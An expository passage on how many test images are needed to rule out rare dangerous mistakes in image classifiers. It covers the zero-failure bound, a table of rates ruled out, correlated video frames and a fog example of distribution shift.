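For some uses, the worrying mistakes are very rare. Suppose a system is allowed to make a certain dangerous mistake at most once in 100,000 images. At that rate, there is a 61% chance of seeing no such mistakes in a test of 50,000 images. One would lower accuracy by 0.002 percentage points, far less than the standard error of about 0.13 points at 90% accuracy.

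If each image independently has a probability p of causing the mistake, then

chance of no mistakes in n images = (1 − p)ⁿ

To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 1/100,000, n is 299,572. A convenient approximation is 3/p, or 300,000.

| Images tested without a mistake | Rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
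|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 17 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 50,000 | about 1 in 16,700 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first row is the size of one ImageNet class in the validation set, 50 images. A model that classifies all 50 correctly could still fail on nearly 6% of new images from that class. The test needs more images if the model makes any mistakes, and a plan that allows one mistake needs about 474,000. The labels must also be far more reliable than ImageNet's, because with thousands of wrong labels, nobody could count a handful of real mistakes without checking each apparent mistake by hand.

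The calculation assumes that the test images are independent, but video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 300,000 frames are less than three hours of film, and a model tends to classify neighbouring frames all correctly or all incorrectly, so the footage provides much less evidence than 300,000 separate scenes.

The limit that a test places on the error rate also holds only if the system meets the same mix of images in use. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake on one in 1,000 foggy images and never on other images, and that 0.1% of the test images are foggy. The overall rate is then one in a million, and the system has a 74% chance of passing a test of 300,000 images without a mistake. At a new site where 20% of images are foggy, the rate is one in 5,000, which is 20 times the limit of one in 100,000 that the test seemed to guarantee. A test on 3,000 foggy images would have had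 a 95% chance of revealing the problem, but somebody would have had to think of testing fog separately.
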